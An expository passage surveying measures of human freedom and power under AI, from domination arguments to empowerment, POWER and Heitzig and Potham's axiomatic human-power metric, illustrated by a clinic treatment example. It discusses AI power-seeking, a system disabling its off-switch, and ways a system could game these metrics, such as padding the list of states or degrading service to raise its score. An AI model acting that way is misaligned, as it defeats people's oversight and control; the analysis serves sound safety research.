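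| Situation | Patient's average menu | System's menu for the patient | Best treatment the patient can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | no system | drug |
| System controls the list but leaves it alone | 3 | 3 | waiting |
| Copies | 1 | 3 | waiting |
| Override | 2 | 3 | waiting |

The last two columns show the patient's dependence on the system, but they are the same whether the system has left the list alone or removed options from it. Only the patient's own menu differs between those cases, so a measurer needs both that menu and one of the other two figures.

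One could try to combine the patient's options and the system's power over them in a single measure by estimating how likely the system is to interfere. If a patient has three treatments to choose from and there is a 1% chance that the system will withdraw all but one, the expected number of treatments is 2.98. Ian Carter argues that the difference between Pettit's conception of freedom and the absence of interference is irrelevant to judging how free people are. If he is right, such an estimate is enough. On Sparrow's view, the system dominates the patient even if it is unlikely to interfere, because it still has the power to do so.

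Guarantees have the opposite problem, because almost anyone could interfere with anyone else. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) objects to Pettit that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. If a measure allowed for everything other people could do together, nobody could guarantee anything, with or without AI. The table avoids this only because it varies the system's behaviour and ignores the possibility that the doctors could also refuse treatment.

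Pettit counts only powers of arbitrary interference, and he treats interference as arbitrary unless the people affected can effectively contest it. If a patient could appeal to someone able to restore any treatment at once, the patient could again guarantee getting the drug, provided the system could not block the appeal. Sparrow doubts that any such check would work on a superintelligence, which could presumably outwit attempts to limit its power.

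Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people grounds to want God not to exist, since a perfectly good God could interfere in their choices too. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject one of Sparrow's premises. This reply mainly concerns whether domination is bad enough to avoid, so it does not remove the need to detect domination.

Sparrow and Luck also disagree about a system whose design prevents it from ever wanting to harm people. Sparrow questions whether such a system would still be an agent, while Luck points out that most people cannot form a desire to torture a child and are still agents. Basteck and Lojkine's measure depends on which preferences the system might have. If it could only want to leave the list alone, its menu for the patient shrinks to one item, but that score would rest on a claim about the system's motives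 that the clinic would find hard to check. If the clinic instead removes the system's access to the list, the menu shrinks to one item whatever the system wants.

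## Empowerment and related measures in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed their own measures of what an agent can bring about, mostly without reference to freedom rankings. The best known is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed in *Empowerment* as a general-purpose aim for animals and robots that have no particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction with the same title, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even if they have no wine to open, because it leaves them better prepared. Kreps valued flexibility for a similar reason, but his theory uses the preferences a person might come to have, while empowerment is defined without any preferences.

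### Actions as messages

Empowerment comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a state S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely states have 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. H(S | A) is the average entropy that remains once an observer knows the action A. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty:

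I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Suppose a patient in Before asks for each of the three treatments equally often. An observer who doesn't know the request faces log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the treatment. Knowing the request removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1.58 bits. If the clinic gave everyone the drug, there would be no uncertainty to remove and the mutual information would be 0.

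Mutual information also depends on how often the patient makes each request. It would be 0 in Before for a patient who always asks for the drug. Channel capacity avoids this by taking the highest mutual information that any pattern of inputs could produce. Engineers use it to find how much information a noisy telephone line can reliably carry. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensor readings as the message received, and define empowerment as the capacity of this channel:

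empowerment = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions p(a),

where A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent perceives afterwards. The distribution p(a) is only a device for working out what the agent could do. Nobody assumes that the agent really behaves that way.

In most versions of empowerment, the agent chooses all n actions in advance. This understates the control of a patient who can try a drug first and ask for surgery only if it fails. Closed-loop versions therefore let later actions depend on what has happened so far, although Salge and colleagues expected this to make little difference in most cases.

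### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state. Empowerment is then log₂ N, where N is the number of different states the agent can reach:

1. Knowing the actions leaves no doubt about the state, so H(S | A) = 0 and I(A; S) = H(S).
2. H(S) is never more than log₂ N. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p(s)), and an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The average of 1/p(s), weighted by p(s), is the number of states that have a positive probability, which is at most N.
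3. The agent can attain this maximum by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing between these sequences with equal probability.

Since log₂ N rises with N, empowerment ranks situations by their number of reachable states. This is the counting ranking applied to states instead of options, so it meets all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculate empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid that can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring squares at each step. The agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some of these squares and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent then controls the box's position as well as its own. If the agent cannot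 perceive the box, being able to push it makes no difference to empowerment.

Empowerment counts actions with the same effect as one, but it provides no way of deciding which effects are the same. The result depends on which states the agent can tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, since the visible page is the same but the reader feels a different hand move. The same question applies to the five brands in Copies. The patient's empowerment is 1.58 bits in Before. In Copies, it is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits if each brand leads to its own state, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits if the state records only the active ingredient.

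Empowerment also counts states that nobody would want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one policy, an AI system blocks all the goals but lets the person flip one of seven switches, or do nothing, at each step. The switches affect nothing the person could care about, but they allow 8³ = 512 different histories, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. Under another policy, the system freezes the switches and lets the person reach any one of the goals at any of the three steps, or none, which allows 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories and gives 3.70 bits. An AI system that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore offer the switches and block every goal.

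### Noise and the axioms

When actions have uncertain results, empowerment no longer simply counts states. In Override, asking for each treatment equally often carries the most information. The treatment then has an entropy of log₂ 3. Given the request, the remaining entropy is

(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 − 1/3,

so empowerment is exactly 1/3 bit. This is a steep fall from 1.58 bits, considering that patients still get what they ask for two times out of three.

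Part of the reason is that an observer who sees only the treatment can't tell whether the system followed the patient's request. If the clinic told each patient by letter whether the system had ignored their request, and the measurer counted the letter as part of the resulting state, empowerment would rise to ½ × log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits, although nobody's treatment would change. This increase makes some sense if the aim is to measure perceived control, as it was for Klyubin and colleagues, but it is a flaw in a measure of power over one's treatment.

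For noisy channels, researchers usually find the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action the same probability. For each action a it then calculates

d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)],

which measures how much the results of that action differ from the average results of all the actions. It multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power of d(a), rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats.

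Suppose a clinic offers surgery and waiting, each with certainty, and adds the option of tossing a coin between them. The average results are half surgery and half waiting, so d is 1 for each treatment and 0 for the coin toss. The probability of the coin toss starts at 1/3 and falls to 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and so on towards 0, while the estimate of empowerment rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and then 8/9, approaching 1 bit. Surgery and waiting already gave 1 bit, so the new option doesn't increase empowerment, which violates strict monotonicity.

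Other axioms fail too. The table treats each action as an option and calls two options different if they lead to different odds.

| Axiom | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | holds | holds |
| Monotonicity | holds | holds |
| Strict monotonicity, from one option to two | holds | holds |
| Strict monotonicity for larger sets | holds | fails |
| Independence for adding options | holds | fails |
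| Independence for removing options | holds | fails |

Anonymity holds because a single action carries no information, even if its result is uncertain. Monotonicity holds because an agent can always assign probability 0 to a new action.

Independence fails when the same option is added to two tied sets. A patient who can only have surgery and one who can only have the coin toss both have 0 bits. If the clinic also offers each of them waiting, the first patient has 1 bit but the second has only 0.32. Removing an option can also break a tie. {surgery, waiting} ties with {surgery, waiting, coin toss}, but without waiting, {surgery} ranks below {surgery, coin toss}.

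Pattanaik and Xu wanted to give up independence because it ignores how similar options are. When actions have noisy outcomes, empowerment accounts for one kind of similarity, the overlap between the outcome probabilities of different actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) represents each action's outcome probabilities as a point and relates empowerment to the size of the shape these points span. The coin toss lies inside the shape, so it adds no empowerment, just as options inside the existing range add nothing under Klemisch-Ahlert's rule.

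But empowerment can also stay the same when a new option lies outside the shape. Suppose patients in Override may ask only for surgery or waiting, and either request gives them a 1/6 chance of the drug. Their empowerment is 0.23 bits. The clinic then also lets them leave the decision to the lottery, which gives each treatment a probability of 1/3. This doubles their best chance of getting the drug, but d for the new option is only 0.12 bits. An action contributes only if its d is at least as high as the capacity, so empowerment stays at 0.23 bits even though patients who want the drug are better off.

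Empowerment is hard to calculate for realistic situations. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) estimates empowerment from a sample. No general method exists for continuous states and actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the effects of actions as linear with random noise, and divides the agent's limited effort among the directions in which the agent can influence the state. *AvE* (2020), which concerns AI assistants that try to empower people, found existing estimation methods too slow for training with humans.

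### What people could do and what they do

Estimating another person's empowerment also requires knowing what would happen if they did things they never do. A simpler approach is to calculate mutual information under the policy the person actually follows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls this effective empowerment. Its version measures how much each action reveals about a randomly chosen later state and sums these amounts over time, giving less weight to later actions. Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom in games uses the same quantity, so if a patient always asks for the drug, neither measure counts the patient's other options.

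*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* connects effective empowerment to people's interests by proving that, if the measure looks far enough ahead, it gives a lower bound on the average reward a person obtains. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state of the world and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over those states, but people care about very few of the things they could change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out a further tension between maximising the information that actions carry, which requires randomness, and pursuing a goal rationally, which tends to involve little randomness.

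Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, propose three measures that need only observations of how the world changes:

- Discrete choice is the number of states that the person has some chance of being in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the person's next action.

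Entropic choice, discrete choice and immediate choice all use the person's actual policy. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals effective empowerment, and its maximum over all policies is empowerment. Discrete choice equals the number N from the earlier proof if the person takes every action at least occasionally. Immediate choice equals one-step entropic choice if no two actions lead to the same state.

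The measures give different results when there is noise. The table compares a patient who asks for each treatment equally often with one who always asks for the drug. All figures are in bits except those for discrete choice, which are numbers of states.

| Measure | Varied requests, Before | Varied requests, Override | Always the drug, Before | Always the drug, Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.58 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.33 |
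| Effective empowerment | 1.58 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrete choice | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Entropic choice | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Immediate choice | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |

Discrete and entropic choice count all variety as the patient's choice, whatever its source. For the patient who always wants the drug, they score Override above Before, because the system's lottery sometimes produces a treatment that this patient never asked for. Franzmeyer and colleagues correct for this by calculating entropic choice conditional on the AI system's actions. If the possible actions are obeying the patient and assigning a particular treatment, the scores in Override become 0.79 bits for the patient with varied requests and 0 for the patient who always wants the drug. This correction removes only variety that comes from the system, so if a pharmacist mixed up the prescriptions, entropic choice would still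 count the mistakes as choice.

People can have full empowerment and still not get what they want. Suppose the system permanently applies one of the earlier secret codes that swap treatments. Each request still leads to a different treatment, so empowerment remains 1.58 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a noisy example with two goals. With one interface, the person reaches the intended goal 90% of the time, and with a swapped version they never reach it, yet an observer can learn the same 0.9 bits about the goal from either. A patient who discovered the code could use it to get the treatment they wanted, so empowerment is accurate for someone who knows how the system works but overstates the control of someone who doesn't.

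If the system instead draws one of the three codes at random each morning, patients who don't know the code have 0 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, knowing more about the current situation can raise an agent's empowerment and never lowers it. The system could therefore give these patients 1.58 bits by publishing the day's code before they choose. But if it published the code only after they chose, and the measurer included the code in the resulting state, the score would also be 1.58 bits, even though the patients could no longer use it.

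### POWER and expected indirect utility

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure power by what an agent could achieve under many different goals. They were studying whether AI systems with a wide range of goals would tend to seek power over their environment. Their measure, POWER, averages the best value that an agent could attain from a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

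The reward function R assigns a reward to each state, and V* is the value of the best policy under R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward.

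POWER is Arrow's expected indirect utility, applied to a menu of futures:

1. Each policy leads to a future, which consists of the shares of time that the agent spends in each state from the next step on. Later time counts for less, and the shares add up to 1. Call the set of all such futures F.
2. Under reward function j, the utility of a future is each state's share multiplied by its reward, added up over all states. The best policy attains the highest utility in F, which is the indirect utility uⱼ(F).
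3. If reward function j has probability pⱼ, the average is p₁u₁(F) + p₂u₂(F) + …, which is Arrow's formula.

Suppose each treatment leads to a lasting state, the patient's favourite treatment gives a reward of 1 and the others 0, and each treatment is equally likely to be the favourite. POWER is then 1 in Before, 1/3 in Copies and 2/3 in Override for any γ, as with Arrow's measure. But Turner and colleagues also use a distribution that gives each state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of k such rewards averages k/(k + 1), so when outcomes are certain, POWER again ranks opportunity sets by how many outcomes they offer.

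| Measure | Before | Copies | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, each brand a separate state | 1.58 | 2.32 | 0.33 |
| Empowerment, brands as one state | 1.58 | 0 | 0.33 |
| POWER, independent rewards, each brand a separate state | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| POWER, independent rewards, brands as one state | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| POWER, one favourite treatment worth 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Foster found the same result for Arrow's measure when every ordering of the options was equally likely. If rewards are independent, how a patient feels about one brand of a drug gives no information about how they feel about another brand of the same drug.

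Turner and colleagues also compare states without settling on one distribution of rewards. Suppose relabelling the states turns one state's useful futures into a subset of another's. For every distribution under which the state with fewer futures has more POWER, swapping the labels gives a distribution under which it has less. The state with more futures therefore has at least as much POWER under at least half of the relabelled distributions. This method combines set inclusion with a form of anonymity, and it has the same problem with copies. If each brand is a separate state, relabelling makes the three treatments in Before match three of the five brands, so Copies ranks above Before under most relabellings. Turner and colleagues note that some of these distributions may be more likely in practice than others, which matters a great deal here.

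Like empowerment, POWER stays the same when a coin toss between surgery and waiting is added to those two options, because the mixture is never better than both of them. But POWER does rise when patients in Override who could ask only for surgery or waiting can also leave the choice to the lottery. If one favourite treatment is worth 1, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.56. With independent rewards, POWER rises whenever a new future lies outside the range of the existing ones, so it fits Klemisch-Ahlert's idea of range better than empowerment does.

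Turner and colleagues have two further objections to empowerment. It depends on an arbitrary number of steps, and in one of their examples its value alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even. It also measures control over only the final state, not over what happens on the way. They concede that empowerment could use whole histories instead, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version does. That would deal with the second objection, but the measurer would still have to choose a number of steps.

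POWER's main weakness is that it assumes the agent chooses perfectly. For example, some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but people can't win the lottery whenever they like. Turner and colleagues define a version that replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, turning left gives easy access to two final states. Turning right gives access to three, but reaching two of them requires finding specific actions among an astronomical number of others. With independent rewards, a perfect agent has power 3/4 if it turns right and 2/3 if it turns left. An agent that can't find the hidden actions gets only 1/2 from turning right, so it has more power on the left. This version could also distinguish two patients with the same list if one of them can't follow the clinic's explanations, but the measurer would need to know which policy each patient would follow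 under each possible goal.

### The AI system's options and the patient's

Two related measures come from research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ], taken over all policies,

where N is the number of steps that the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability compares the current state with a baseline state and averages the losses of reachability over all states, leaving out any gains. Simply asking whether the agent can return to the baseline would not be enough, because breaking one vase would then count as much as breaking a hundred.

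Attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an action a by

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the highest value that the agent could attain under auxiliary reward function i after taking the action. They scale this penalty and subtract it from the reward for the agent's task. With one reward function for each state, this becomes a version of relative reachability that counts gains as well as losses.

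In both cases the agent is the AI system. Heitzig and Potham object that these measures therefore leave out what people can do. In Copies, the system controls the clinic's list. If it can put surgery back tomorrow, withdrawing it from patients today hardly changes what the system can reach, so the system receives almost no penalty. Giving patients control of the list would reduce what the system can reach, so it might be penalized for giving power back.

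Turner and colleagues count gains for a reason that does concern people. A system that disables its off-switch can achieve more under most reward functions, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain. Limiting the system's gains may protect people indirectly, but it is of little use when the system already controls the clinic. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists other limits of the original method. The method requires finding the best policy for every auxiliary reward function, offers no principled way to set the size of the penalty, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will still occur.

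A measurer can also apply the formulas to the patient instead. The table does this for the change from Before to Copies, with equal weight on each treatment or brand. It shows how much the results depend on how gains are handled.

| Way of combining changes | Brands separate | Brands as one |
|---|---|---|
| Gains offset losses, as in POWER | gain of 2/7 | loss of 2/3 |
| Losses only, as in relative reachability | loss of 2/7 | loss of 2/3 |
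| All changes, as in attainable utility preservation | change of 6/7 | change of 2/3 |

If the brands are counted separately, the patient loses surgery and waiting and gains four brands. Counting only losses means the new brands cannot make up for the missing treatments. This protects against added copies better than any complete ranking discussed so far, and it doesn't require first deciding to merge the brands. But the system could still make the loss look smaller by adding brands to the list of states, because the measure averages over that list.

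The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, with the sushi uneaten, an AI system has a reason to stop the person eating it. They prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment and to include its delayed effects. This comparison suits a penalty for individual actions better than a running measure of disempowerment, because last month's losses become part of this month's baseline. If a system withdrew surgery in May, the measure would record no further loss in June, although the patients would still be without it.

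In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure the loss to people other than the user. They subtract a bystander's effective empowerment under the assistant's learned policy from its value under a reference policy, such as acting at random. They chose empowerment over reachability because a state can remain reachable when other agents or outside forces bring it about. Suppose the clinic's system gives every patient surgery, the drug and waiting in turn, whatever they ask for. Every treatment is still reachable with certainty, so undiscounted reachability shows no loss, even from the patient's position. Empowerment falls to 0 because the patient's requests no longer affect anything.

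## A measure of human power derived from axioms for AI systems

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a measure of human power that, unlike empowerment, starts from the goals a person might have. In 2026 they derived most of it from axioms, making the measure the closest existing link between freedom rankings and reinforcement learning. They want AI systems to use it as their objective, and so try to increase human power instead of carrying out a task. A regulator could also use the formulas to track how much power people have.

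### The chance of attaining a goal

A goal, as before, is a set of states of the world, such as every state in which the patient has had surgery. The AI system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would act if they had each one. The person's capability C for a goal then follows from three rules:

- C = 1 if the present state is in the goal.
- C = 0 if the process has ended outside the goal.
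- Otherwise, C is γ times the average capability in the next state, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The average depends on what the person would do to pursue the goal, what other people are likely to do, and what the system does. The capability C is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to attain in two steps has a capability of 0.81.

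These rules follow only partly from axioms. Heitzig and Potham assume, among other things, that capability is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and that capability before the goal is attained depends only on how capability is distributed over the possible next states. Together with an independence axiom like the one in expected utility theory, these assumptions imply that capability is some increasing function of an average of transformed capabilities, but they don't determine the function or the transformation. Heitzig and Potham thought it "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" than to add axioms they could not defend well, so they chose the simplest option, a plain average multiplied by γ.

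Since C depends on what people would do, it can differ between patients with the same list of treatments. In Before, a patient who would ask for whatever they wanted has a capability of 1 for each treatment. One who always accepts the system's advice to take the drug has a capability of 1 for the drug and 0 for the others. But changing what patients want doesn't change the score. If the system talks a patient out of surgery, their capability for surgery stays at 1 as long as they would still ask for it if they wanted it. Both results depend on how accurately the system models the patient.

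### From goals to individual power

A person's individual power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals g, and ζ is a number greater than 1. Seven axioms lead to this formula:

- Neutrality: power depends on how attainable the goals are, but not on which goals they are.
- Monotonicity: power rises continuously with the capability for each goal.
- Independence: if a person is equally able to attain some goal in two situations, the level of that ability doesn't affect how the situations rank.
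- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- Reliability: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delay: discounting all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change how situations rank.
- Additivity: power over two unconnected parts of life is the sum of the power over each.

The first four axioms require power to be an increasing function of a sum of f(C) over the goals. Foster conjectured a sum of the same form for options that belong to a set only to some degree. The reliability axiom makes f curve upwards, and the delay axiom then restricts f(C) to the form C^ζ with ζ above 1. Additivity makes the increasing function a logarithm. For example, a patient who can choose among three treatments and, separately, between two meals can attain six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 + log₂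 2.

If every goal is either certain or impossible, these axioms imply all three of Pattanaik and Xu's. Neutrality implies anonymity, and monotonicity implies strict monotonicity. Changing the same goal from impossible to certain in two situations is equivalent to adding the same option to two sets, so the two independence axioms are also equivalent. Individual power must therefore rank situations by the number of attainable goals, and it equals log₂ k when k goals are attainable. Unlike empowerment, individual power still satisfies independence (between goals) when outcomes are uncertain.

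Reliability is an unusual axiom, because it favours inequality between goals. Heitzig and Potham defend it by saying that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. But suppose that the system in Override always obeyed requests for the drug, obeyed half of the requests for waiting, and sent the other half to the lottery along with everyone who asked for surgery. The patient's chances of getting what they ask for would be 1, 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 2/3 for each treatment. The average is the same, but with ζ = 2 the patient's power rises from 0.42 to 0.64 bits. The system could improve its score by giving worse service to patients who want surgery.

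No axiom fixes the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by comparing a person who chooses between k outcomes with one whose outcome is drawn from them by an even lottery. The first person has log₂ k bits of power and the second has (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They suggest that the second score should be the negative of the first, −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2. This argument rests more on elegance than on anything about power, and the choice of ζ affects how the patient's situations rank.

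### The patient's power in bits

The table assumes that there is no discounting, that ζ is 2, that the treatments are the only goals, and that patients ask for what they want.

| Situation | Capability for each goal | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 for each of three | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Override | 2/3 for each of three | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Copies, each brand a goal | 1 for each of five | 2.32 | 2.32 |
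| Copies, the drug as one goal | 1 for the drug | 0 | 0 |
| A lottery decides everything | 1/3 for each of three | −1.58 | 0 |

Heitzig and Potham also require every state, including the patient's current one, to belong to some goal. This requirement keeps individual power from falling below 0, and here it would raise every score without changing their order.

The measure detects the loss in Override, but its result for Copies depends on the list of goals, just as empowerment depends on the list of states. Neutrality causes this dependence, as anonymity did for counting.

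The last row shows that individual power measures more than influence. The patient has no influence whether the clinic gives everyone the drug or a lottery decides, but the lottery scores 1.58 bits lower because its results are unpredictable. Unpredictability also lowers Override's score. If the system obeyed fewer than about 37% of requests, Override would score below a clinic that forced the drug on everyone. At the actual rate of one half, the same would happen with any ζ above about 2.7. Whether Override is worse than Copies therefore depends partly on ζ, whose value Heitzig and Potham chose for its symmetry. With ζ = 1, which the reliability axiom rules out, the sum inside the logarithm would be 3 in Before, 2 in Override and 1 in Copies, the same as Basteck and Lojkine's average menu sizes.

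### How power and empowerment are related

For a single choice, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment if ζ = 1, each final state is a goal and the person chooses perfectly. The proof has three steps:

1. For each state, take the highest probability with which any action leads to it. Let M be the sum of these probabilities, so that I = log₂ M. Dividing each of them by M gives a probability distribution q.
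2. No action leads to a state s with a probability above M × q(s). The average of log₂ [p(s | a) / q(s)] over the results of any action a is therefore at most log₂ M.
3. Mutual information is a similar average, taken over all actions and with the overall distribution p(s) in place of q(s). Since p(s) gives the lowest average of any distribution, mutual information cannot exceed log₂ M either.

In Override, power is 1 bit and empowerment is 1/3 bit. For higher values of ζ, the theorem concerns a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for noise, (ζ − 1) H(S | A), so ordinary empowerment can be higher than individual power, as in the lottery. The inequality can also fail for people who make mistakes, because mistakes lower their individual power but not their empowerment. For longer sequences of choices, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture similar results.

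Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, place a third quantity between the two. Goal revelation is how much an observer can learn about the goal someone pursued by watching what happens. Individual power sets a minimum for it, and empowerment a maximum. They also derive a minimum that a measurer could estimate from a system's logs:

goal revelation ≥ P log₂ (P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

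P is the share of cases in which people attain the goal they pursued. Q is the rate at which people would attain a goal by chance, calculated as the average number of goals an outcome satisfies divided by the number of possible goals.

Suppose the clinic's patients are equally likely to want each of the three treatments, so Q is 1/3. The formula gives 1.58 bits in Before, where P is 1, 0.33 bits in Override, where P is 2/3, and 0 bits in Copies, where P is 1/3. It also gives 0.58 bits if patients never get what they want, so a measurer must check that P is higher than Q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the formula for monitoring but not for training, because using the measurement to reward a system would corrupt the measurement. The formula also requires someone to record what each patient wanted, which clinic records often omit.

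### Adding up people, time and uncertainty

An AI system that increases one person's power can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, point out that earlier work on empowering assistants considered one person in isolation, although homes and hospitals are promising places to use them. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone affected as follows:

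P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where P now stands for present aggregate power, the sum covers all people, and ξ is a positive number. The axioms again include anonymity, this time between people, as well as monotonicity, independence and the delay axiom. Another requires that adding a person with unlimited power change nothing. To get this formula, one must also assume either that shifting power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases the total, or that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another. Either assumption is enough. With only one person, additivity must hold as before. The size of ξ remains open and determines how strongly the measure protects people with little power.

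Suppose k + 1 people have one bit each, which is a choice between two certain outcomes. If one of them loses this last bit, no gain to the other k can make up for the loss, provided that k ≤ 2^ξ − 1:

1. Before the loss, these people contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) to the sum, which is at most 1.
2. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits alone contributes 2⁰ = 1, and the others still contribute something, however powerful they become.
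3. The sum has therefore increased, so P has fallen.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1, which prevents any gain to one person from outweighing the loss of another person's last bit. They relate this to the idea of minimal individual rights. The protection is weak in large groups. In a clinic where 1,000 patients have one bit each, taking away one patient's last bit would count as an improvement if each of the others gained 0.002 bits. To rule this out, ξ would have to be about 10. A patient with one bit would then carry about a thousandth of the weight of a patient with none, so what happened to anyone but the least powerful would hardly affect the measure.

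The trade-offs are milder for people with many options. With ξ = 1, taking one option from a person who has many requires giving at least two to someone with equally many, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

The last two steps combine present power over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ].

Here Pₜ is aggregate power t time steps from now, γᵣ is the system's own discount factor, and E is the average over possible futures. At both steps the axioms allow three kinds of formula, which favour even distributions of power, uneven ones or neither. Heitzig and Potham choose the kind that favours steady power over time (η > 0) and certainty about the future (ρ > 0), to give the system those incentives.

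| Step | What the axioms settle | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for a goal | a function of averaged, transformed capabilities | the simplest functions, and the discount γ |
| Individual power | the logarithm of a sum of C^ζ, with ζ above 1 | the list of goals, and the value of ζ |
| Power of everyone now | the formula for P | the value of ξ |
| Power over time | one of three formulas, with a discount | preferring steady power, and the values of η and γᵣ |
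| Uncertain futures | one of three formulas | preferring certainty, and the value of ρ |

Heitzig and Potham combine power across people before combining it over time, because this gives a figure for the present and makes it possible to compare generations. Welfare philosophers more often use the reverse order, which here would mean first working out each person's power over a lifetime and then combining people. Combining people first is more useful for measuring disempowerment, since people can compare this year's figure with last year's without forecasting anyone's life.

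### What a system using the measure would do

A system guided by L would not always take the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham make higher-scoring actions more likely, by a factor that depends on the difference in bits. With the setting in their 2025 simulation, an action that scores one bit higher would be 32 times as likely. They want this restraint because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a system that pursued it without limit might sacrifice those.

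They then work out how such a system would behave in small models. In one, someone who makes mistakes chooses from menus of different lengths. Suppose a patient picks the treatment they want from a list of three 80% of the time, and the chance falls as the list grows in the way a common model of imperfect choice predicts.

| Treatments on the list | Chance of picking the one wanted | Individual power |
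|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 0.94 |
| 7 | 57% | 1.19 |
| 20 | 30% | 0.81 |

The best menu here has seven treatments. In general, the best length is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. A system that maximised empowerment would keep adding treatments. But even this limit is generous, and few doctors would consider the best menu helpful when ζ = 2, because it is always so long that the person picks wrongly almost half the time.

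The system would sometimes ask for confirmation. In the model, a person who wants one of two things gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each order or confirmation takes one time step, discounted by a factor of 0.99. If the system obeys at once, the person's capability for either goal is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.964, but asking twice gives only 0.958, so the system asks once. With the same figures, Heitzig and Potham found in 2025 that the system would ask twice, because they did not discount the final, successful round. The pragmatic choice of how to discount therefore affects behaviour that users would notice.

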